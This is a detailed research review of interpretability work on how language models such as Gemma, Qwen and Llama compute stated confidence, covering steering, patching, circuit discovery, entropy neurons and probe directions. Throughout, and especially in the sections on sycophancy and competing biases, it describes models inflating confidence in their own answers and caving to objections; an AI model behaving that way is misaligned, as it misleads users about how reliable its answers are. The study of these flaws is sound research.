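The test should also include users who are right. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic and genuine agreement are nearly indistinguishable in early layers, so a vector from those layers could suppress both. If every user in the evaluation is wrong, a model that has started disagreeing with everyone will get a perfect score.

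## Where and when a model computes its stated confidence

When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model might evaluate the answer at that point, by attending back to the question and the answer, or it might retrieve an evaluation it made before the request. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call these accounts "just-in-time" and "cached retrieval". If cached retrieval is right, the evaluation may already be inflated before the user asks for it.

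The researchers, from Google DeepMind, ran most of their tests on the company's 62-layer model Gemma 3 27B. The model first answered several thousand trivia questions, 77.4% of them correctly. In a second run, the prompt showed it a question and its earlier answer, followed by a newline and long instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model's next token began the rating. The ratings were moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

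Most of the experiments focus on two tokens, the newline after the answer and the final colon. At the newline, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating, so it must have computed any evaluation stored there before reading the request.

That doesn't quite show that the model evaluates an answer while writing it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a transformer computes the same activations whether it writes a text or reads it, but this is true only if the preceding text is also the same. Here the prompt began with a notice that the model would see one of its own earlier answers, and this notice may itself encourage the model to evaluate the answer.

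### Steering one position at a time

The researchers built a steering vector by taking the difference between Gemma's average activations for 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added or subtracted the vector at one position and one layer at a time on 200 other questions.

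| Position steered | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
| Last token of the answer | Clear |
| Newline after the answer | Clear, strongest at layers 21–25 |
| Token after that newline | None |
| Earlier colon, near the end of the instructions | None |
| Final colon | Clear, strongest at layers 30–35 |

Steering the newline affected the model's rating, which should not have happened if the model computed the rating at the final colon using only the question and answer tokens. The effect also appears in earlier layers at the newline than at the final colon, as expected if the signal travels from the newline to the colon.

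Kumaran and colleagues' strongest steering pushed activations slightly outside the natural range, although they report that their interventions stayed within it. The steered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.995 to the unsteered ones, while the natural range starts at about 0.997. But steering at the same strength moved activations at the token after the newline about as far without changing the rating, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the effect.

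### Patching, ablation and swaps

Steering can work at a site that the model doesn't normally use, so the researchers also tested the newline by patching in natural activations. They first replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other questions. This removed the information that identified the answer, and Gemma's high ratings fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original activation at one position and layer.

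Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered nothing (−1.4%). For example, a 24.3% recovery would raise a rating that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05 back to about 0.24. The newline therefore carries some of the signal on its own, even when later positions can't read the answer. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered almost everything, which was inevitable because the network computes the rating directly from that position.

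Mean ablation tests whether the model's confidence rating depends on the newline when the answer is intact. Replacing the newline's activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials disrupted some ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the final colon had an effect only after about layer 30. Ablating the token after the newline had no effect.

The newline could still hold a copy of the answer instead of an evaluation of it. To test this, the researchers swapped the newline's activation between questions. An activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. The effects were largest at layer 26. Swaps between trials with similar confidence controlled for the disruption that any foreign activation causes.

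The swaps rule out disruption, but they don't fully establish that the newline stores confidence itself. It might store cues, such as an obscure topic or an odd-looking answer, that later layers convert into a rating. Swapping those cues would also shift the rating towards the other trial's.

### Tracing the route by blocking attention

The researchers traced the signal by setting attention weights between chosen positions to zero, for every head in 12 consecutive layers at a time. They used a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and has few tokens between the newline and the final colon. They then repeated some of the tests with the long prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between those two positions.

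| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon reading the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the newline | about 21%, at layers 30–36 |
| Short | Newline reading the answer | about 20%, at layers 22–28 |
| Long | Final colon reading the newline | no effect |
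| Long | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading the answer's last token | 50% |
| Long | The same, but with the newline still able to read it | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens reading any of the answer | 70% |
| Long | The same, but with the newline still able to read it | 40% |

In the short prompt, the signal moves from the answer to the newline at around layers 22 to 28, and from there to the final colon at around layers 30 to 36. These ranges are approximate because each intervention blocks attention across 12 layers. The effects are also modest. When attention from the final colon to the newline was blocked, the share of ratings that changed was only about 11 percentage points higher than in the control.

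In the long prompt, the signal seems to travel from the newline to the final colon through the tokens between them. Cutting the direct connection from the newline to the colon had no effect, but stopping all later tokens from attending to the newline changed 20% of ratings.

These results are strong evidence against the strictest just-in-time account, in which the final colon draws all the information used for the rating from the question and the answer. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which tokens after the start of the request do some of the evaluation. In the last test, later tokens could receive information about the answer only through the newline, and 40% of ratings still changed, so some of the information that determines the rating probably reaches those tokens directly from the answer.

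### What the newline contains

Kumaran and colleagues summarised the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including the average and the lowest. Together, these summaries explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings, and adding the activations at the newline token explained another 38%. This suggests that Gemma's stated confidence is not a readout of token probabilities.

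That 38% is the peak across layers, at layer 40. In the short prompt, most of the information that the final colon position takes from earlier tokens has already reached it by that layer. The figure therefore measures what a probe can decode at the newline, which may be more than the model uses.

The colon just before the answer gives further evidence against a simple readout of token probabilities. The network produces the answer's first token from that position, but steering, patching and ablating it had no effect on the rating. Probes there explained about 20% of the variance in ratings, compared with about 75% at the newline. (These figures are for total variance, so they aren't comparable with the 38%.)

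Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline holds a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75).

A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), suggests that much of the extra information concerns the model's willingness to stand by its answer. Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to answer questions and later to decide whether to show each answer to a user or abstain. A probe on the activations right after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines how confidence influences such decisions.

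### Positions where confidence is readable but steering fails

Probes could also read confidence at the token after the newline and at the earlier colon in the instructions, where steering had no effect. The information may reach these positions through attention without the model using it for the rating.

But failed steering at one such position is weak evidence that the position plays no part. In the long prompt, blocking the direct connection had no effect, so some of the tokens after the newline must be passing the signal on. If many do, changing one of them may make no noticeable difference.

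In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found a similar redundancy between the newline and the last token of the answer. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked whether each was correct. The model labeled 98% of the right answers correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones. They measured how well these verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones using d′, which is 0 when there is no separation.

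Corrupting the answer tokens lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline at layer 30 recovered 74% of the loss, and restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 recovered nearly all of it. But ablating the newline while leaving the answer intact had no effect. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token left d′ at 0.82, and ablating both that token and the newline lowered it to 0.31.

The model therefore seems to begin evaluating its answer at the answer's last token and to store a second copy of the evaluation at the newline. The original study set the last token aside, even though steering it worked, because that token is part of the answer as well as a possible store of confidence, which makes it harder to interpret than the newline.

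### Other models and other routes

The main pattern also appeared with a 0–100 rating, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba. Interventions at the newline changed the rating, interventions at the next token didn't, and the final colon mattered in later layers. Steering had a weaker effect in Qwen than in Gemma. On the multiple-choice questions, swapping in a high-confidence newline tended to raise ratings, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

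Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping the newline changed its ratings, but ablating the newline had no effect. Probes predicted confidence better as the reasoning went on, and by its last token they did about as well as at the newline. If the model can retrieve the signal from the reasoning at the final colon, it doesn't need the copy at the newline.

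*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) raises doubts about whether models use their written reasoning when they rate an answer. The study masked increasing amounts of the reasoning in two vision-language models. Average stated confidence fell modestly as the masked share rose to 75%, then went back up when all the reasoning was masked. But a model's average confidence can stay high without its reasoning even if the model can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

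Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues think that cached retrieval is the dominant route in the settings they tested and that other routes may contribute. There is good evidence that this route exists, because several different interventions point to the same position and the same order of layers. Its dominance is less certain, given the 24.3% recovery from patching and the 40% of ratings that changed even when the newline could still attend to the answer.

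Models also store conclusions other than confidence for later use. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes prompts in which one field determines the right action, such as an order status of "shipped", which means the model should deny a request. As the model reads on, it writes the conclusion into the activations of later tokens, and a small set of late-layer heads retrieves it when the model decides. The field's own activations account for less than 1% of the effect on the decision.

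Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues changed the whole residual stream at a position and blocked all the heads in a range of layers together. They therefore located the positions and layers involved in stated confidence, but not the individual MLP layers or the heads that retrieve it. Zhao and colleagues searched for individual components and found that those that inflate stated confidence are mostly in the middle and late layers.

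### Neurons that regulate confidence in the next token

Earlier research linked individual neurons to a different kind of confidence, the probability a model gives to its next token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the final MLP layer of models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons make the next-token distribution sharper or flatter, with little effect on which token is most likely.

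They work through layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the network converts it into logits. Leaving out some learned constants, the conversion is

$$\text{logits}=W_U\,\frac{x-\bar x}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $x$ is the final residual stream, $\bar x$ is the average of its entries, $\sigma(x)$ is their standard deviation, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the stream have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by $W_U$. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. A larger output from such a neuron increases $\sigma(x)$, which shrinks all the logits together.

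For example, suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits are 4 and 2, which gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If an entropy neuron doubles $\sigma(x)$, the logits become 2 and 1 and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, so the first token is still more likely, but by a smaller margin.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues ablated six entropy neurons, first letting $\sigma(x)$ change and then holding it fixed. Holding $\sigma(x)$ fixed removed a large part of the neurons' effect, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed that the entropy neurons are inactive in versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation.

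When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small becomes very sure of the next token, and one of these neurons makes its prediction less sharp. Limiting the neuron to its normal activity reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by up to 70%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the penalty for confident mistakes.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which shift a model's predictions towards or away from each token's frequency in ordinary text. Entropy neurons may do more than adjust how sharp predictions are. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating them has a larger effect than ablating random neurons on whether a model relies on its prompt or its stored knowledge.

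Entropy neurons are a poor explanation for inflated stated confidence. If they shrink all the logits when a model is about to write "Almost certain", that rating becomes less probable but still has the highest logit. A model that always picks the most likely token would therefore give the same rating.

Entropy neurons also don't explain why chat models differ from their base models in next-token confidence. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral models and found largely the same entropy neurons in both.

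## The components that inflate confidence in wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for the components that inflate stated confidence. They used 14,267 questions from PopQA and 3,610 from NQOpen, which both ask for short factual answers, and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

### Measuring the pull towards high ratings

The model first answers a question and then, in a second turn, rates its answer from 0 to 99. A written rating has no gradient, so the researchers work with the logits at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating. They define a target-set logit difference (TSLD):

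$$\text{TSLD}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H}\text{logit}(c)-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L}\text{logit}(c)$$

$H$ is a set of high ratings (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) and $L$ a set of low ones (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30). If a number takes more than one token, only its first token counts. For the wrong answers used in the search, the average TSLD on PopQA was 10.05 in Qwen, which means that a typical high rating is about 23,000 times as probable as a typical low one. In Llama it was 4.79, or about 120 times as probable.

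Subtracting the logits of the low ratings helps distinguish a drop in expressed confidence from general damage to the network. An intervention that damages the network might lower all logits equally, which would leave the difference unchanged.

TSLD follows the written rating fairly well. When the researchers changed the answer in the prompt, the change in TSLD correlated with the change in the rating at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama. Four other pairs of number sets gave at least nine of the same top ten components in Qwen, which suggests that the choice of numbers matters little. However, this is a weaker test than it appears, because Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits. The default sets therefore compare 7, 8 and 9 with 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the alternatives start with mostly the same digits.

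### Replacing the wrong answer with the true one

Activation patching needs two nearly identical prompts. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", which is wrong. One prompt keeps this answer and asks for a rating. The other puts the true answer, "politician", in the model's turn and leaves everything else unchanged. Zhao and colleagues did this for every wrong answer and computed

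$$\Delta_{\text{TSLD}}=\text{TSLD}_{\text{true answer}}-\text{TSLD}_{\text{own wrong answer}}$$

With the true answer in place, confidence fell sharply in some cases, rose in others and hardly changed in the rest. The researchers kept only the cases where it fell by more than a set threshold. They argue that averaging over all the cases would let opposite effects cancel out.

Zhao and colleagues then scored every connection with EAP-IG, the gradient method from Hanna and colleagues, using five steps. They ranked each head and MLP layer by adding up the scores of its connections and averaging over the selected cases. They call the result the "Confidence Mover Circuit".

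| Model | In the top ten on every dataset tested | Largest effects when ablated alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MLP layers 24–28, 30 and 35; head 24.5 | MLP 30, then MLP 35 and MLP 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Heads 14.3 and 13.18; MLP layers 0, 14, 23, 25 and 27 | Head 14.3, then MLP 27 and head 13.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MLP layers 18–21 and 23–27 | |

Head 14.3 is head 3 in layer 14, where layers are numbered from 0. The search covered all three datasets for the 3-billion-parameter models but only PopQA and NQOpen for Qwen2.5-7B.

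In Qwen2.5-3B, the circuit consists almost entirely of MLP layers from 24 to 35, the last third of the network. Llama's circuit is more mixed, with two attention heads from the middle layers among its highest-ranked components. Eight of Qwen's top ten components and seven of Llama's were the same on all three datasets.

MLP layers dominate partly because a whole MLP layer counts as one component, while the 16 attention heads beside it are counted separately. Many heads with small effects could together matter as much as an MLP layer without any of them reaching the top ten.

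On NQOpen, the 7-billion-parameter model's top ten components are its last ten MLP layers, 18 to 27. On PopQA, they are nine of those layers plus one head. The result replicates well, but it is another reason for caution because it narrows the behaviour down only to the MLP layers in the last third of the network.

### What the ablation checks establish

The full graph has 527,743 connections in Qwen2.5-3B and 693,267 in Llama. Zhao and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring ones and gave the rest their values from the run with the true answer. Faithfulness passed 70% with 2,000 to 3,000 connections and levelled off above 85% as they added more. They then removed only the top 3,000 connections, about half a percent of the total.

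| Model and dataset | TSLD before | Drop without the circuit | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 10.05 | 7.92 | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 9.68 | 7.25 | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 4.79 | 3.56 | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 4.55 | 3.37 | 74.1% |

Most of the pull towards high ratings therefore passes through a small share of the connections. Removing these connections eliminates three quarters of the pull, so the others don't make up for much of the loss.

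The component checks are harder to interpret. The researchers replaced a component's output at the final position with its output from the run with the true answer. Replacing the outputs of all ten components together in Qwen lowered TSLD roughly as much as changing the answer itself. But a late layer's output already depends on earlier layers, so a large effect shows that these layers carry the signal, though they may not produce it.

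A late layer could also matter for almost any rating the model writes, just as Chen and colleagues' answer-retrieval heads matter for almost any answer. Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on the same questions for the components that recall the fact, and 3 of the top ten matched those of the confidence circuit. The confidence circuit is therefore not just the part of the network that produces any answer. A closer comparison would be a task where the model rates something else from 0 to 99, such as the question's difficulty. If the same MLP layers ranked highest, they would be components for writing ratings, not specifically for confidence.

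The early MLP layers in Llama that ranked high but had no effect when ablated alone were layers 0, 1 and 2 on PopQA and layers 0, 3 and 4 on NQOpen. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these layers only relay information. The test can't establish that, because it replaced outputs only at the final position. The token there is the same in both runs, and hardly any information about the answer has reached that position in such early layers. Their outputs there would be nearly identical in both runs, so replacing them would change nothing, whatever the layers do at the answer's own tokens.

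The same limit applies to the circuit as a whole. Gemma 3 27B seems to evaluate its answer at the end of that answer and later pass the evaluation to the final position. Ablations at the final position can identify the components that turn this evaluation into a rating. If the evaluation is already too high when it reaches that position, the components that inflated it are elsewhere.

### Another wrong answer lowers confidence almost as much

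The paper's most important control, reported in its appendix, tests whether the circuit responds to error. If it does, replacing the wrong answer with the true one should lower confidence far more than replacing it with a different wrong one. The researchers repeated the search in Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA with four kinds of replacement.

| Replacement for "architect" | Example | Mean change in TSLD | Top-ten components shared |
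|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Same meaning, other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

A plausible wrong answer had 91% of the effect of the true one and identified the same ten components. An absurd answer lowered confidence slightly more than the true one did. The true answer's small advantage over the plausible wrong one may not be due to its truth, because the researchers had selected these cases for a large drop in confidence with the true answer.

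The model didn't choose any of the four replacements. The experiment compares the model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in a substituted one, and finds the components that carry the difference. Zhao and colleagues accept this in the appendix, where they write that the model is confident "in what it said, not in what is true".

This considerably weakens the paper's main claim. Its abstract describes a circuit that drives overconfidence, which suggests a fault that occurs when the model is wrong, but the evidence supports a circuit that raises confidence in whatever the model has answered. The search used only questions the model got wrong, so it can't show whether the same components also raise confidence in correct answers, though they probably do. Repeating the search after replacing correct answers with wrong ones would settle this.

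Intervening on these components lowers expected calibration error, but if they don't respond to correctness, the intervention should also lower confidence in right answers.

The circuit also depends somewhat on how the request is worded. The search found eight of the same top ten components with "How certain are you that it is correct?" but only six with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" With the second of these wordings, the true answer lowered TSLD by 3.35, compared with 7.07 for the original wording in the same test.

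### The effect of selecting cases

Selecting only the cases where confidence collapses makes the signal cleaner, but it narrows what the percentages cover. TSLD was both the criterion for selecting cases and the quantity the search tried to explain. A completeness of 79% applies only to wrong answers that the model rated highly and whose replacements it rated much lower, not to all overconfidence. A model can also be overconfident because it rates every answer at 90, but the selection excludes those cases because replacing the answer doesn't change the rating.

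Selection also helps explain why any replacement lowers confidence. A case enters the search partly because TSLD is unusually high for the model's own answer, so almost any other answer will score lower.

Zhao and colleagues then ran the same search on the opposite cases, where the true answer raised confidence. The top components were mostly attention heads, including 26.3, 28.4 and 35.3, along with MLP layers 13 and 19. None of the top ten was in the original circuit. The researchers think this confirms that the first circuit is specific to the collapse of confidence.

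That conclusion depends on whether the ranking uses the sign of each score. Suppose MLP layer 30 accounts for the difference in confidence in both groups. Its score is positive in the first group, where the model's own answer gets the higher confidence, and negative in the second, where the true answer does. A ranking from the most positive score down would put the layer first in one group and last in the other, so the lists would not overlap even though the same layer was responsible in both. Ranking by absolute value would avoid this.

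If the separation is real, it is the more interesting of the two results. It would mean that Qwen has a second route by which an answer affects confidence, and that this route favours true answers in at least some cases. That second route would be the one to work on to strengthen the link between confidence and correctness. But it needs the same control as the first, which is to test plausible wrong answers in the opposite cases. Without that, we can't tell whether these components respond to the truth or to any answer that looks better than the model's own.

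### How far stated confidence depends on the answer

Zhao and colleagues connect their control to an earlier claim about behaviour. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argued that stated confidence hardly depends on the answer at all, and that this is a primary cause of overconfidence. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same question with different answers, up to 30 for each TriviaQA question, and compared the probabilities the model then assigned to each possible rating. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two such distributions $P$ and $Q$:

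$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.693. Most pairs of answers were close to 0, with a long tail of larger values. The researchers counted anything up to 0.1 as nearly the same.

That threshold is loose. Suppose a model chooses between only two ratings, "high" and "low", and gives "high" a probability of 90% after one answer and 55% after another. The divergence is 0.08, so this pair would count as nearly the same, although most users would consider the difference large.

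The other evidence supports this. The rating drew less on the answer than on the question, as measured by attention weights accumulated over the layers. When the researchers replaced the answer with padding tokens, the models still favoured high ratings.

Zhao and colleagues' results support the claim that confidence hardly depends on whether the answer is correct, but not the broader claim that it hardly depends on the answer at all. In their selected cases, changing the answer lowered TSLD by about 8, which is a very strong dependence. This is compatible with Seo and colleagues' findings if the selected cases come from the long tail that Seo and colleagues observed, and the cases that Zhao and colleagues discarded as neutral resemble the majority. The circuit would then explain confidence where the answer matters, but not the more common kind of overconfidence, in which the model gives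 a high rating regardless of the answer.

The effect of removing information about the answer may also vary by model. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the information that identified the answer dropped high confidence ratings to the lowest class, the opposite of what Seo and colleagues saw with padding. The two experiments removed the information in different ways, and Gemma 3 27B is about three times as large as the largest model in the *ADVICE* experiments. Its stated confidence was also more informative to begin with.

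To test their causal claim, Seo and colleagues paired a right answer to each question with a wrong one sampled from the same model, then trained the model to rate the right one higher. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.062 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77, while accuracy hardly changed. This alone is weak evidence about the cause of overconfidence, since training a model on which answers are right should improve its ratings whatever the cause.

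In a reduced version of the training, the researchers dropped the parts that told the model which answer to rate higher and only required the two distributions to differ. ECE still fell to 0.086, from 0.230 for a model trained only to write the correct answers, and the Brier score fell from 0.256 to 0.167. Lowering every rating can't explain the drop in Brier score, because a model that is right 71% of the time and always states 71% scores 0.206. Making confidence depend on the answer was therefore enough to make it more informative, at least in this model, though training on the correct answers may have given the model some indication of which ones to rate higher.

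### Confidence in the model's own answers

If the circuit responds to whether an answer is the model's own, ownership should also affect confidence in other settings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested this by having six open-weight models rate their confidence in identical answers, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Their confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was in their own turn. Calibration improved without retraining when the answer was presented as the user's.

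In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, every answer was in the model's turn, so position can't explain the drop in confidence. A model's confidence in an answer is apparently higher both when the answer is in the model's own turn and when it is the one the model would have written. This fits Kumaran's conclusion that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit to an answer, while token probabilities follow the evidence for it more closely.

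*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also provides good evidence that deference to the user isn't the main source of overconfidence in its tests. If deference dominated the ratings, models should have rated the user's answers higher than their own, but they rated them lower. The tests don't rule out a link between sycophancy and overconfidence, because the user only supplied an answer and didn't dispute one.

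### Do sycophancy and overconfidence share components?

Researchers have located both sycophancy and overconfidence in Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the sycophancy heads that Genadi and colleagues identified are in the middle layers, as are the two heads in Zhao and colleagues' overconfidence circuit, 14.3 and 13.18. A natural next step is to check whether those two are also sycophancy heads.

The published results don't allow this. Genadi and colleagues' heat map sorts the heads within each layer by probe accuracy, so it doesn't show which head is which, and the text doesn't identify them either. They have released their code, so rerunning the probes should recover the head numbers. Even then, a match would be weak evidence. If the top 32 sycophancy heads all came from eight middle layers, which contain 192 heads, any given head in those layers would have a one-in-six chance of being among them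 by chance alone. The sycophancy heads may also be detecting only the model's apology.

Other maps of sycophancy don't help, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Pandey studied Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B, and head numbers don't correspond between models. No published study appears to have looked for the components of both sycophancy and overconfidence in one model.

Most of these components seem to differ, judging by what we know about their functions. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads encode the answer the user has proposed. In Zhao and colleagues' prompts the user proposes no answer, so these heads would have nothing to encode. Pandey's heads respond differently to true and false claims, while the confidence circuit hardly distinguishes the two.

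Overlap is most plausible for the heads that suppress the model's answer after "Are you sure?". A request to rate an answer resembles that question, and one of Zhao and colleagues' alternative prompts was "How certain are you that it is correct?". The same heads might lower confidence when the model rates its answer and contribute to a reversal when it is asked if it is sure, but this is untested speculation. Some overlap in the last MLP layers is also likely, but it would mean little because those layers help produce almost any output.

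### Two biases that push in opposite directions

The closest study of sycophancy and overconfidence together measures models' behaviour, not their components. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked why models can be both stubborn and easily swayed. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

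Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then presented advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and Gemma chose again. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blank, and the first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx". The study measured confidence as the rescaled probability of the answer's letter, not as stated confidence.

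Showing Gemma its own first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21, although this added no new information. When advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden but only 39% of the time if it was visible. The effect of seeing the answer disappeared when the prompt attributed it to another model.

The second bias works the other way. With the first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to contradiction 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule would justify, while its reaction to agreement was about right (1.1 times). Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

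$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.63$$

That is a drop of 0.17, so Gemma should keep its answer. If the drop were 2.6 times as large, its confidence would fall to about 0.37 and it would switch.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as much as to contradiction. But if sycophancy means giving way to a user, only the reaction to contradiction matters, and Gemma's was excessive. The contradiction also came from another model rather than the user, which is a stronger reason to doubt that sycophancy is the full explanation. Some of what looks like deference to users may be a general oversensitivity to contradiction.

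If the confidence circuit produces the first bias, suppressing it could make a model less overconfident but also easier to talk out of a correct answer. Gemma's behaviour makes this a reasonable worry. When its first answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below 0.77, Gemma usually gave in to an adviser with 50% accuracy. Above that level, it usually kept its answer.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found much less protection against objections from users. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured how firmly a model held an answer by its log-probability advantage over the wrong alternative before any objection:

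$$\text{gap}_0=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{alternative})$$

They sorted the questions into five groups by this gap. When the user's objection named the alternative, most of the fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. If that result extends to stated confidence, lowering a model's stated confidence might do little to increase this kind of sycophancy.

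An experiment on Llama-3.2-3B could test the connection directly. Researchers would suppress heads 14.3 and 13.18 and the late MLP layers while the model responds to a challenge, and compare the sycophancy rate with the rate after suppressing random heads and other late layers. They would also suppress the sycophancy heads while the model rates its answers. If the two behaviours share components that raise confidence in the model's own answer, suppressing the first set should make the model give in more often, and suppressing the sycophancy heads should change its ratings even when no user has objected.

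## Stated confidence and likely correctness as separate directions

The components that raise stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B respond almost equally to true answers and to plausible wrong ones. The model could still encode its chances of being right elsewhere in its activations. Miao and Ungar (2026) report in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models encode how likely they are to be right and how confident they claim to be along two nearly perpendicular directions. On this view, overconfidence is a "readout failure", in which the information exists but the model doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

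### Three prompts and two probes

Miao and Ungar studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with three prompts. For a mathematics problem, these were:

| Prompt | Task | How the prompt ends |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Solve the problem step by step | The format for the final answer |
| Rate only | Rate from 0 to 100 the confidence of solving it, without solving it | "Confidence:" |
| Both | Rate first, then solve | The format for the final answer |

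The activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the ratings are forecasts. In the experiments described earlier, Gemma 3 27B rated answers it had already given.

To measure likely correctness, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and recorded the share that were right. They trained a probe to predict this share from the answer-only activations, using ridge regression (linear regression that penalises large weights). A second ridge probe predicted the stated rating from the rate-only activations. On test data, R² (the share of variance a probe explains) reached 0.55 for correctness and 0.85 for stated confidence. These figures come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, as do the published layer-by-layer comparisons of the two directions. The abstract reports the same pattern for all three models and four datasets.

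The correctness probe may work partly by detecting how hard a mathematics problem is, which it could predict from the topic and length alone. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the text would show how much the activations add. The researchers found that steering along the confidence direction changes the ratings, but they report no such test for the correctness direction, so we don't know whether the model uses the correctness information that the probe reads.

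### How far apart the directions are

The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so two random directions would also be nearly orthogonal, typically with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3584}\approx0.017$, ignoring the sign. Noise in either probe also pushes the cosine towards zero, and the probes used activations from different prompts, which could lower it further.

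Another estimate in the same paper is probably better. Miao and Ungar computed one difference-of-means direction between high and low stated confidence and another between high and low accuracy. With the rate-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions was near zero in early layers and rose to +0.26 at layer 21, about 15 times the typical value for random directions. The two are therefore weakly aligned in later layers.

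### Checks on whole subspaces

Two fitted directions can also be orthogonal by accident. Many different weight vectors may predict the same target about equally well, so two probes could miss directions that correctness and confidence share. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each target, removing each probe's direction from the activations before fitting the next probe. They first compressed the activations to 200 dimensions, which kept over 96% of the variance.

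| Check | Result across layers |
|---|---|
| Average angle between the two sets of directions | 76.0° to 79.6° (random sets: 79.1°) |
| Smallest angle between them | 56.8° at layer 3, above 62° in later layers |
| Highest correlation between readings from the two sets | 0.40 at layer 6, 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers |
| Confidence R² left after removing the correctness directions | 96% to 99% |
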